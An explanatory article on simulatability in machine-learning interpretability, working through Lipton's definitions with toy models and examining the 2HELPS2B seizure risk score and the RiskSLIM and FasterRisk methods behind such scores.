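# Simulatability: machine-learning models simple enough for a person to run by hand

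## What it means for a person to run a model by hand

A machine-learning model is simulatable if a person can take an input, work through every calculation in the model in a reasonable time, and arrive at the model's prediction. A doctor does this when adding up a few points on a paper risk chart, but nobody does it with the software that unlocks a phone by recognising a face. The idea belongs to the study of interpretability, a loose term for the ways people can understand what a model does.

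The usual definition comes from Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton objected to researchers' habit of calling linear models interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable without saying what "interpretable" meant. He concluded that the term covers several distinct properties, and that a model's family alone does not make it simple enough to run by hand.

### Four models and one late train

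A model here is a function that takes numbers as input and returns a prediction. A person chooses the form of the function, and a training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples with known answers. After training, the parameters stay fixed and running the model is arithmetic, so in principle a person with enough paper could run any model by hand.

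Suppose a railway wants to predict whether a train will arrive more than five minutes late. It has three inputs: whether it is snowing (1 or 0), whether it is rush hour (1 or 0), and how many minutes late the train was at the previous station. Today it is snowing, it is not rush hour, and the train was 4 minutes late. The four models below are invented, but their forms are standard.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. With inputs of 1, 0 and 4, weights of 5, 2 and 0.5, and a constant of 1, the predicted train delay is 1 + 5×1 + 2×0 + 0.5×4 = 8 minutes. The model has four parameters, and running it takes three multiplications and a sum.

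A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. For example, if it is snowing and the train is more than 3 minutes behind, predict "late"; otherwise, if it is rush hour and the train is more than 4 minutes behind, predict "late"; otherwise, predict "on time". If the first rule applies, the person predicts "late" without checking the rest of the list.

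A decision tree is a branching series of questions. This one begins with "Is it snowing?" A yes leads to "Is the train more than 3 minutes behind?" and a no leads to "Is it rush hour?" In either branch, a yes to the second question means late and a no means on time. Today's answers are yes and yes, so the prediction is late, reached using two of the tree's three questions.

A neural network stacks small linear models in layers, with a simple non-linear step in between. The commonest such step, called ReLU, replaces any negative number with zero. Take a network with two units in its middle layer:

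- Unit A computes 2×snow + 1×rush hour + 0.5×minutes − 3, which today is 2 + 0 + 2 − 3 = 1.
- Unit B computes −2×snow + 3×rush hour + 0.25×minutes − 1, which today is −2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = −2, and ReLU turns that into 0.
- The output is 4 + 3×A + 2×B = 7 minutes, so the train will be late.

That calculation took eleven parameters and eight multiplications. No step is harder than those in the linear model, but there are more of them, and the meaning of unit A is less obvious.

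Some real models are small enough to run by hand. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a seven-line rule list that estimates the risk of stroke within a year for people with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. The list was trained on the records of 12,586 patients. One example is a 72-year-old who once had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode) and has none of the other listed conditions. The first line covers people over 60 with paralysis of one side of the body, and the second covers people with a cerebrovascular disorder, so neither applies. The third covers people who have had a transient ischaemic attack, and gives a risk of 23.8%. For a 65-year-old with none of the conditions, the first line that applies is the sixth, which gives 4.6%, and a person can work out either result in a few seconds.

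### Three levels of transparency

Lipton divided the field's claims about interpretability into those about transparency, meaning how the model works, and those about post-hoc explanation, meaning what else someone can extract from a trained model. He separated transparency into three levels.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. In Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", the test is whether a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

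Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. A question in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly one input is associated with the outcome.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, the shape of the error that training minimises is known, and training provably reaches a single best solution, provided no input is a linear combination of the others. Neural networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still sort models by Lipton's three levels, but they use "algorithmic transparency" for models whose path from input to output can be examined, which is a property of the finished model rather than its training.

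Post-hoc explanations don't change how a model works. One common kind, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. Another is a sentence that a separate model writes to accompany a prediction. Lipton described a system in which one model chose actions and a second, trained on the explanations of human players, put the strategy into words. Those words may sound plausible without describing what the first model did. He thought post-hoc explanation was the only kind of interpretability that people themselves have, since they may decide by one process and explain the decision by another. Its advantage is that the model stays the same and so loses no accuracy. But it has no built-in check, so a false explanation can go unnoticed indefinitely. Running a model by hand does have one, because anyone who makes no mistakes must reach the model's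 prediction.

"Simulatability" now also has a second meaning, which applies to post-hoc explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. An enormous network, which is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, could score well by this definition because the person predicts its outputs from a description instead of working through its calculations.

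### Readable parts, runnable wholes

A model can be simulatable but not decomposable, meaning that a person can run it by hand without understanding its parts. For example, a linear model with three inputs might use the formula 0.7×z₁ − 1.2×z₂ + 0.4×z₃. For inputs of 2, 1 and 5, the answer is 1.4 − 1.2 + 2.0 = 2.2, which a schoolchild can check. But if each input is a blend of 400 laboratory measurements computed by an earlier program, the person still gets 2.2 and has no idea what about the patient produced it.

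Lipton's definition also leaves open where the model begins. If the three blends in the example count as part of the model, running it from the raw measurements takes 1,200 more multiplications, and it is no longer clear that anyone can run it. Claims that models with engineered inputs are simulatable usually depend on treating the engineering as separate from the model.

Lipton thought that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, and that these inputs can be hard to understand. He cited his own study of clinical time series as an example. Neural networks tend to use raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something to people. Engineered inputs can still be understandable, though. Murdoch and colleagues describe a project to detect clouds over arctic ice in satellite images, in which researchers worked with climate scientists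 to design three features. A simple statistical model using those features was accurate, and its inputs still made sense to its users.

The reverse case is an additive model, which has a separate curve for each input and adds up the heights of the curves at the inputs' values. Murdoch and colleagues discuss one that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia, built on data from 14,199 patients with 46 features. It also has terms for pairs of features, which a person can view as heat maps. When researchers inspected the terms separately, they found that the model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying, although asthma actually raises the risk. Hospitals had treated pneumonia patients with asthma so aggressively that they survived more often. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given those patients low priority. The researchers could spot the error by reading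 one term, without running the model.

A person can still read every curve in an additive model with 300 curves, but running the model means taking 300 slightly inexact readings from separate charts and adding them up. The model is therefore decomposable but not simulatable, at least for someone with limited time. Billa et al. likewise classify additive models as computationally complex but decomposable.

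### A weight that changes sign

Lipton warned against taking the meaning of a weight for granted, even when every input has a plain name. In a model that predicts flu, for example, the weight on "vaccinated" may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. (The version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in *Communications of the ACM* calls the weight a coefficient.) He gave no numbers, but others have worked through very similar cases.

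Rojanaworarit (2020), in *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox*, simulated 320 patients with chronic lung disease, half of them vaccinated. Flu-related respiratory infections occurred in 47.5% of the vaccinated patients and 40% of the unvaccinated. A linear model with vaccination as its only input therefore gives vaccination a weight of +0.08, as if the vaccine did harm. But in the simulation, as often happens in practice, doctors vaccinated the sickest patients first, so three quarters of the vaccinated had severe disease, compared with one quarter of the unvaccinated. The infection rate was 15% with the vaccine and 30% without it among patients with milder disease, and 58% with it and 70% without it among severe cases. Adding severity as a second input changes the weight on vaccination to −0.14.

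Both models are about as easy to run as a model can be, and their arithmetic is correct. The first weight describes how vaccinated and unvaccinated patients differ overall, while the second describes how they differ among patients of equal severity. A person who runs the one-input model by hand sees the +0.08 clearly but may well draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The reversal occurs in real records too. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder, 2015) reviewed 23 observational studies of flu vaccines. In a British study of people aged 65 and over, vaccinated people's odds of going to hospital with flu or pneumonia were 1.18 times those of unvaccinated people before adjustment, and 0.79 times after the researchers adjusted for age, risk group and repeat prescriptions. Most of the studies showed no such reversal, and averaged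 by outcome, adjustment raised the vaccine's estimated effectiveness by only 7 to 12%. Even after adjustment, nine of the 23 studies found a significant "effect" of the vaccine outside the flu season, when there was almost no virus for it to work against. The weight therefore still reflected some other difference between the groups. I would read Lipton's example as a warning about what a weight can mean, with a sign change as an extreme case rather than a routine one.

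### Size and steps

Lipton noted that "simple enough to run" could refer to either the total size of the model or the amount of computation needed for a single prediction. These two numbers are the same for some models but very different for decision trees.

A full decision tree of depth 10 has one question in the top row and twice as many in each row below, for a total of 1,023. A person running the tree on one input follows a single path and answers only 10 of them. Each extra row roughly doubles the size of the tree but adds only one question to the path. With a dense linear model of 1,000 inputs, the person has to use all 1,000 weights for every prediction.

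| Model | Size | Used for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Full decision tree, depth 10 | 1,023 questions | 10 |
| Full decision tree, depth 20 | 1,048,575 questions | 20 |
| Stroke rule list | 6 conditions and a default | 1 to 6 conditions |
| Dense linear model, 1,000 inputs | 1,000 weights | 1,000 |
| Sparse linear model, 1,000 inputs, 5 non-zero weights | 5 weights | 5 |
| Network with 10 inputs and 5 middle units | 61 parameters | 61 |

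The choice between the two measures can reverse a ranking. To compare different families of models with a single number, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) proposed "decision complexity" in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*. They defined it as the minimum number of parameters a trained model needs to make a prediction on a new case, and offered it as a measure of part of simulatability. For a linear model it equals the number of inputs, plus one if there is a constant, and for a network it equals the number of connections. For a tree they count every question and every end point, although one case follows only a single path. By their count the full tree of depth 10 scores 2,047 and the dense linear model about 1,000, so the tree looks about twice as complex, even though it takes 10 steps to run and the linear model takes 1,000.

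I think the right measure depends on who is using the tree. A clerk processing one application cares only about the questions on its path, but an inspector who wants to know what the tree would do with any application has to consider all 1,023 questions, because running one case shows almost nothing about the branches it never reached.

### How long is a reasonable time?

Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but argued that the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude because human cognition is so limited.

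A rough calculation supports his claim. Suppose a step, such as one multiplication or one question, takes five seconds. A person then completes 12 steps in a minute, 720 in an hour and 5,760 in an eight-hour day. Someone willing to spend a whole working day on the task can therefore complete 480 times as many steps as someone willing to spend a minute, a difference of less than three orders of magnitude. Someone who did nothing else for a 40-year career would complete about 50 million steps, but a frontier language model needs more than that to produce a single word. People can therefore disagree about whether the 1,000-weight linear model, which takes nearly an hour and a half, is simulatable, but the language model clearly is not.

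Errors, as well as patience, limit what a person can run by hand. If a careful person gets each step right 99.9% of the time and slips occur independently, they will get all ten steps of a ten-step model right 99% of the time, but all thousand steps of a thousand-step model right only 37% of the time. The kind of step matters too. Checking whether a patient is over 60 is easier than multiplying two decimals, and in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people simulated decision trees more reliably than logistic regressions (a kind of linear model) or neural networks.

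Lipton drew his best-known conclusion from the limit on time. If interpretability depends on whether a person can finish the calculation, then linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because each family includes models far too big to run by hand. A compact neural network might be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree.

A neural network can be much smaller than a decision tree that does the same job. Suppose the input is a form with 20 boxes, and the model reports whether the number of ticked boxes is odd. The tree can never stop early, because any box it has not yet examined could change the answer, so it must be a full tree of depth 20, with 1,048,575 questions. A network can do the job with 20 middle units, where the first switches on if at least one box is ticked, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output adds the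 units with alternating weights of +1 and −1, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The network has 440 parameters, most of them equal to 1, and would fit on a page.

His claim is weaker for the number of steps. The tree in this example still needs only 20 questions per form, while the network strictly needs 420 multiplications. When the inputs are yes-or-no, a sensible tree never repeats a question along a path, so the path cannot be longer than the number of inputs that matter, and a network has to read all of those inputs every time. A compact network can take fewer steps than a huge tree only when the inputs are numbers and the tree has to test the same input repeatedly against different cut-offs.

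The label "tree" guarantees even less than this suggests. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward network with ReLU units has a decision tree that gives exactly the same output on every input. For the late-train network, the tree checks whether unit A's sum is positive, then whether unit B's is. Each of the four possible pairs of answers leads to a linear formula. Today's pair, yes and no, leads to −5 + 6×snow + 3×rush hour + 1.5×minutes, which gives 7 as before. This works well with two units, but with 40 the tree could have as many as a trillion end points, and the paper itself identifies finding and storing them all as the difficulty. If all trees counted as simulatable, even trees this large would.

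The theory of computation provides a serious argument on the other side. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to answer questions about a model's prediction, such as what is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it. For linear models, and for a class of diagrams that includes decision trees, a computer can answer that question in time that grows moderately with the size of the model. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which few experts believe. Finding the smallest set of input values that settles the prediction by itself was also hardest for neural networks. That task was easier for linear models than for the tree-like diagrams, but counting how many completions of a partly filled input lead to a yes was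 easier for the diagrams.

So the families provably differ on these questions, but running the model is not one of them. Running is quick, relative to the model's size, for all three families. The results also concern the worst case as models grow, whereas Lipton was discussing particular models of particular sizes, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability. I think the two positions are compatible. Belonging to a family does not make a model simulatable, as Lipton argues, but the folk belief is right that many follow-up questions are easier to answer once someone has a tree or a linear model. Later work suggests that family and size interact. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) found that when a model combines the outputs of several smaller ones, keeping the number small makes explanations efficient to compute if the smaller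 models are trees, but not if they are linear.

Lipton argued that linear models are more algorithmically transparent than neural networks, but that they stop being simulatable when they have too many inputs and stop being decomposable when those inputs are too heavily engineered. He thought networks had a clear advantage for some kinds of post-hoc explanation, because they learn rich representations that people can visualise or put into words.

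### Stricter and more formal definitions

Murdoch and colleagues call a model simulatable if the person for whom the interpretation is intended can "internally simulate and reason about its entire decision-making process" for an arbitrary input. This definition resembles Lipton's but is much stricter. The simulation must be internal, which seems to rule out pencil and paper, and the person must reason about the process as well as carry it out. The definition also covers the entire process, which suggests that the model's total size matters rather than the length of one path. The seven-line stroke list meets this definition. The full tree of depth 10 surely does not, since nobody can keep 1,023 questions in their head, although it passes Lipton's test if one counts the steps along one path. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge that simulatability is a very strong constraint, which a model can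 generally meet only when it has few inputs and the underlying relationship is simple.

Two papers from 2026 by overlapping groups try to turn such definitions into mathematics. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from a person who holds a mental model of the machine's model. There are two routes from an input to a prediction in human terms. One can run the real model and translate its output, or translate the input and run the mental model. If the two routes agree for every input, the person can predict the model. They regard this as essential and not sufficient, for someone could predict every output and still not understand the model's internal behaviour. It is also hopeless to verify by brute force. Black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels already come in 2¹⁰⁰ varieties, or about 10³⁰. (They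 compare this with the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is in fact far larger.)

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes the fuller proposal. It defines interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and a limited capacity to compute, and sets three conditions. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user. The model's predictions must depend only on those concepts. The model must also combine them only in ways the user can tractably reason about, which excludes, for instance, a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and".

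The paper's comparison of methods marks ordinary linear models and decision trees as failing all three conditions, because both rely on the assumption that their inputs are already meaningful concepts. The three-input model with opaque blends shows why someone might insist on these conditions. But the assumption looks harmless to me for the stroke list, whose inputs are things like age and a previous diagnosis.

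The paper places both simulatability and decomposability under the third condition, but the formal version does not itself limit the number of inputs. It expresses each condition as a symmetry, a change that should leave the model as it was. The symmetry for "a user who can reason about linear functions" is that the value at any point equals the average of the values at equal distances on either side. A linear function passes that test whether it has three inputs or a million. Excluding the larger function requires a further premise about how many inputs this user can handle, so Lipton's "reasonable time" requirement remains as a premise.

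The most useful part of the proposal is its open discussion of this point. According to the proposal, once the premises are fixed, whether a model satisfies them is a formal matter that needs no volunteers, but the choice of premises depends on the user. The proposal divides testable claims into three kinds. An analytical claim, such as that a model satisfies a given symmetry, can be checked mathematically. An empirical claim, such as that models under a given constraint cannot perform some task, requires an experiment on models. An epistemic claim, such as that a person can correctly predict the model's behaviour on inputs they have not seen, requires a study with people.

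Their experiments show how much the analytical and epistemic kinds can differ. They examined Steerling-8B, a language model whose makers organised its internal workings around some 33,000 labelled concepts, and found that its next-word predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of them. But they judged even 500 too many for a person to inspect directly, and when they restricted the model to 16 concepts, its predictions got worse.

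Under this distinction, Lipton's definition combines an analytical claim with an epistemic one. The analytical claim is that a prediction from a full tree of depth 10 takes ten questions, which anyone can confirm from the tree. The epistemic claim is that a tired nurse will answer those ten questions correctly in the time available, which counting questions cannot establish.

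## A seizure risk score with a few whole-number points

Many critically ill patients have seizures without visible signs. After an acute brain injury, most seizures show only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (Moffet, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020, *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*). The electrodes can stay on for days, but equipment and trained staff are scarce, so hospitals have to decide which patients to keep monitoring.

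The 2HELPS2B score helps with that decision. It is a risk score, a sparse linear model (a weighted sum in which most available inputs have zero weight) whose remaining weights are small whole numbers called points. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, derived it from 5,427 EEG recordings at three American hospitals. The recordings came from 4,772 patients, according to Medical Xpress' *2HELPS2B model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (2017).

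### The items and one patient

The score has six items. The definitions below follow *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020), a later test of the score on new patients.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or periodic pattern that repeats more than twice a second (2 Hz) | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
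| Lateralized periodic discharges, bilateral independent periodic discharges or lateralized rhythmic delta activity | 1 |
| "Plus" features: extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of one of the patterns in the previous row | 1 |
| A prior seizure, either long ago or suspected in the current illness | 1 |
| Brief potentially ictal rhythmic discharges (BIRDs), which are bursts of rhythmic activity shorter than ten seconds | 2 |

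The name is a mnemonic for the list: 2 Hz, Epileptiform, Lateralized, Plus, Seizure, and 2 points for BIRDs. The doctor adds up the points and looks up the risk.

| Total | Predicted risk | Actual rate, original 5,427 recordings | Actual rate, 2,111 new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
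| 5 or more | 88% at 5, over 95% from 6 | 84% | 93% |

*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace with sharp waves over the right side of the brain, recurring 1 to 1.5 times a second, with small bursts of rapid activity. The sharp waves are lateralized periodic discharges, worth 1 point, and the bursts are a plus feature, worth another. The pattern is too slow for the frequency point. If the trace has no isolated spikes or BIRDs but the patient has a history of epilepsy, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the predicted risk is 50%. If the family later explains that the "epilepsy" was fainting, the doctor subtracts a point and the predicted risk drops to 27%.

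To run the model, a person answers six yes-or-no questions, adds up the points (at most 7) and looks up the total in a table. The model is also small enough that a person can work out how it behaves without scoring a particular patient. For instance, a total of 2 or more means that the patient has either BIRDs or at least two of the other five items.

### What the training procedure minimises

Risk scores are about a century old. Ernest Burgess published one for parole in 1928, and people have usually made them by having a panel of experts choose the points or by rounding the weights of a statistical model. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, instead let an algorithm choose whole-number points directly. They call the method RiskSLIM, and it produced 2HELPS2B. It solves this problem:

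minimise (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ·s(xᵢ))) + C₀·‖λ‖₀, with λ in ℒ

- n is the number of recordings in the training data, and i runs over them.
- xᵢ is the list of inputs for recording i, such as 1 for "has BIRDs" and 0 for "has none".
- yᵢ is +1 if the patient went on to have a seizure and −1 if not.
- λ is the list of points, one per available input, plus a constant λ₀.
- s(xᵢ) is the constant plus the patient's points.
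- ‖λ‖₀ counts the inputs with non-zero points, leaving out the constant.
- C₀ is the price of each such input, meaning the largest rise in average loss that the method will accept in exchange for dropping it.
- ℒ is the set of allowed values, for example whole numbers from −5 to 5.

The first term, the logistic loss, measures how badly the predicted probabilities p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) fit what happened. The risk table for 2HELPS2B corresponds to a constant of −3, so the patient above has s = 3 − 3 = 0 and p = 50%. A patient with 5 points has s = 2 and p = 88%. This patient adds 0.13 to the sum if a seizure follows and 2.13 if none does, so confident mistakes add the most.

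In this formula an extra point always multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, about 2.72. That limits the percentages RiskSLIM can produce, and the same values of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% appear in Ustun and Rudin's scores for breast cancer, bank marketing and income. It may also be why 2HELPS2B understates the risk at 2 points in both groups of patients, since no change to a whole-number constant or weight can adjust one row of the table alone.

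In practice, Ustun and Rudin set C₀ close to zero and put a hard limit on the number of inputs, which was six for 2HELPS2B. They can also add other rules to ℒ. For 2HELPS2B, they required the sign of each weight to agree with medical knowledge, so a prior seizure, for example, could not lower the predicted risk. What a weight means still depends on the other inputs in the model, however.

### Why the search is hard

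If the weights could be any real numbers and there were no penalty for using them, the loss would be convex (bowl-shaped), and an algorithm could find the minimum by moving downhill. This doesn't work with whole-number weights, because there is no slope between them to follow. The seizure data had 87 candidate inputs, which gives about 505 million ways to choose six. If each of the six can take ten non-zero values, there are about 500 trillion candidate scores, before counting the constant or ruling out wrong signs. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

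RiskSLIM avoids this by using cutting planes, which are straight-line approximations to the loss curve. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so a few tangents together give a lower bound on the true loss. Searching this bound takes little computation because it doesn't involve the patient data.

In a small invented example, ten patients share one EEG pattern and eight of them have seizures. The model has a single weight λ, which is a whole number from −5 to 5, and no constant or penalty.

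1. Start at λ = 0, where the loss is 0.693 and the slope is −0.3. Draw the tangent.
2. The tangent is lowest at λ = 5, so compute the true loss there. It is 1.007, which is worse. Draw a second tangent.
3. The floor is now the higher of the two tangents at each point. Among whole numbers it is lowest at λ = 1, where its height is 0.393, so no allowed weight can have a loss below 0.393. The true loss at λ = 1 is 0.513. Draw a third tangent.
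4. The lowest point of the floor moves to λ = 2, at 0.444. The true loss there is 0.527. Draw a fourth tangent.
5. The lowest point of the floor is now 0.513, at λ = 1, which equals the best loss found so far. Nothing can beat λ = 1, and the search stops.

The search proved which of the eleven weights was best after computing the loss for only four of them. With many inputs, though, finding the lowest whole-number point of the floor is itself hard, and each new tangent makes it harder. On artificial data with 20 inputs and 50,000 examples, Ustun and Rudin's basic version stalled in its 86th round and had found only a poor risk score after six hours.

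Their improved version, the lattice cutting-plane algorithm, avoids solving that problem in full each time. It first lets the weights be fractions, which makes the floor easy to minimise. If the answer includes a fraction such as 2.4, it splits the search into one region where that weight is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. It adds a tangent only when every weight in an answer is a whole number, and it discards any region whose floor is above the best loss found so far. On the same data, it found a good score in 9 minutes and the best one in just under four hours. With further speed-ups, Ustun and Rudin found a provably optimal score for a version of the seizure problem within 20 minutes.

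When a simple score performs badly, its makers usually can't tell whether they required it to be too simple or failed to find the best score that simple. A proof of optimality rules out the second explanation.

### Why not just round?

The obvious shortcut is to fit a lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of its weights, and then round the weights. A strong enough penalty makes many of them exactly zero before rounding. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the lasso's largest weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

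Rounding reduces the total for someone with only the last three features from 0.85, which more than doubles the odds, to 0. It also gives the first two features equal weight, although the first originally counted for much more. The weights were inaccurate even before rounding, because the penalty that removes weak inputs also shrinks the weights of strong ones.

Scaling up the weights before rounding helps with some of this. Multiplying them all by 3.45 makes the largest equal to 5, and rounding then gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. This keeps the weights in order, but in the logistic formula the first feature now multiplies the odds by 148, compared with about 4 under the original weight.

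Two measures distinguish these faults. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has a seizure scores higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk at each score and the share of patients with that score who had a seizure. Struck told The Hospitalist that calibration was more relevant than AUC for 2HELPS2B. Doctors who choose treatments based on the predicted risk would presumably agree.

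Ustun and Rudin compared the methods on the records of 22,530 released prisoners, allowing each score at most five inputs. Stretching and rounding ranked people almost as well as RiskSLIM did, with an AUC of 0.692 against 0.699, but its calibration error was 24.2%, compared with 2.4% for RiskSLIM. On bank-marketing data, plain rounding set every weight to zero, so the score gave every customer a risk of 11.9%. Its calibration error on the training data was only 0.6%, because 11.3% of the customers opened an account, but its AUC was 0.5.

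The comparison slightly understates how well stretching can work, because a careful statistician would refit the conversion from points to risk afterwards. Ustun and Rudin tried refitting, and it improved calibration, but it could not restore inputs that rounding had deleted or fix scores where the actual risk fell as the points rose. They also acknowledge that real developers use more judgment than went into the baselines.

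### What FasterRisk changed

FasterRisk keeps whole-number points but divides the total by a multiplier m before converting it to a probability. In the ten-patient example, the actual risk is 80%, and RiskSLIM's nearest predictions are 73% (1 point) and 88% (2 points). With 4 points and m = 3, FasterRisk predicts 79%. The user does the same addition as before, and only the printed risk table changes. In one of Liu and colleagues' scores for breast lesions, each point multiplies the odds by about 1.37, so the predicted risk rises in much smaller steps.

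FasterRisk also searches differently, first building a sparse model with fractional weights by adding one input at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each size. It then swaps inputs in and out to collect other models that are nearly as good. For each of these, it tries about 20 multipliers and rounds the weights one at a time, choosing each step to keep the loss low. The user gets a collection of scores and can pick the one that makes the most medical sense.

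In Liu and colleagues' tests, FasterRisk had higher AUCs than RiskSLIM and was generally much faster. On a credit dataset, RiskSLIM hit their 15-minute limit whenever the score had more than one input. FasterRisk can bound how much loss the rounding adds, but unlike RiskSLIM, it can't prove that no better score exists. That is probably a fair trade for a hospital that wants a good score quickly.

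### The cost of using so few points

Ustun and Rudin compare the small scores with ordinary logistic regression on the seizure data. All the figures come from cross-validation, in which they repeatedly trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest.

| Model | Inputs used | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no limits on inputs or weights | 29 | 0.844 | 2.6% |
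| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 | 2.7% |
| RiskSLIM, stricter four-input version | 4 | 0.801 | 2.5% |
| Logistic regression, at most four inputs | 4 | 0.742 | 4.4% |
| The same approach, stretched and rounded | 4 | 0.761 | 12.4% |

Going from 29 fractional weights to six whole numbers lowered AUC by 0.025 and barely worsened calibration. More surprisingly, the four-input model with fractional weights in the fourth row did worse than one restricted to whole numbers. This is probably because its penalty picked worse inputs and shrank their weights, whereas RiskSLIM searched for the best four directly. The table contains only linear models, so it can't show how a neural network would do on the raw traces. The next section covers whether simple models lose accuracy in general.

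### Testing it on new patients

The 2020 study by Struck and colleagues covered 2,111 patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium, of whom 471 had a seizure during monitoring. They had set a target of less than 5% calibration error and narrowly met it, with 4.0% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 6.2%). The AUC was 0.804. Their calibration formula squares the gaps before averaging, so the 4.0% is not strictly comparable with the cross-validation figures in the table above.

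To see whether doctors could use the score early, Struck and colleagues also calculated it from only the first hour of EEG. Its calibration error was 4.2%. Patients with a score of 0 at that point had a 3.1% risk of a seizure within 72 hours, and the researchers concluded that one hour of recording was enough for these patients. They recommended 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for 2 or more.

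Hsiao and colleagues tested the score at a Taipei hospital that had no continuous EEG. They used 670 routine recordings, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long, and excluded 26 that already showed a seizure. The score predicted seizures in the next 24 hours with an AUC of 0.881. No patient with a score of 0 had a seizure in that period, compared with 12% of those with a score of 1 and all five patients with a score of 4 or more.

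That looks better than the original result, but much of it may come from prior seizure, the one item that needs no EEG. Of the 295 recordings from patients with a prior seizure, 79 (27%) were followed by a seizure within a day, compared with 7 of the other 349 (2%). Only three recordings had BIRDs, so the study provides little evidence about the 2-point item. Most of the seizures it counted were convulsive, whereas the score was originally meant to predict seizures that only an EEG reveals.

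Hospitals have also begun to use the total to communicate. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a three-site hospital system that wrote the score into its EEG reports to help non-specialists decide how long to monitor. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, a study at several hospitals, examined whether the score is associated with slow recovery and death, and cautions against using it alone for prognosis.

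### Someone still has to read the EEG

Five of the six inputs to 2HELPS2B require expert work before the doctor can add up the points. A 20-minute EEG recording in Taipei, from 21 electrodes sampled 250 times a second, contains about 6.3 million numbers, which a trained reader reduces to five yes-or-no answers. Lipton's definition of simulatability doesn't specify where a model begins, and whether 2HELPS2B meets it depends largely on that choice. Anyone who can count to seven can run the score from the six answers, but a layperson can't run it from the EEG trace, and even a neurologist who recognises a pattern could hardly write down every step involved in recognising it.

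The definitions are strict. To count as BIRDs, for example, the waves must repeat more than four times a second, at consistent intervals, at least six in a row, for between half a second and ten seconds, and they must not be a normal variant. A patient with BIRDs and a prior seizure has 3 points and an estimated risk of 50%. If the person reading the EEG misses the burst but adds the points correctly, the total is 1, the estimated risk is 12%, and the recommended monitoring falls from at least 24 hours to 12.

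The designers' main reply is that neurologists already train extensively to recognise these patterns and use them to judge a patient's risk. According to Struck, Ustun and colleagues, neurologists lacked a validated way to combine the findings. The score replaces only that last step, and it is short enough for specialists to check against what they know. The 2020 study adds that readers who use the standard vocabulary for these patterns show high agreement.

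The validation gives them some further support. Struck and colleagues took the items from the hospitals' own EEG reports and medical records, and treated anything undocumented as absent, so the 4.0% error already includes the mistakes those readers made. But all six centres belong to a research consortium for critical-care EEG, and readers elsewhere may be less practised. In the Taipei study, a general neurologist first reported each recording and an epilepsy specialist reviewed it later. Comparing the two readings could have helped here, but Hsiao and colleagues did not do so.

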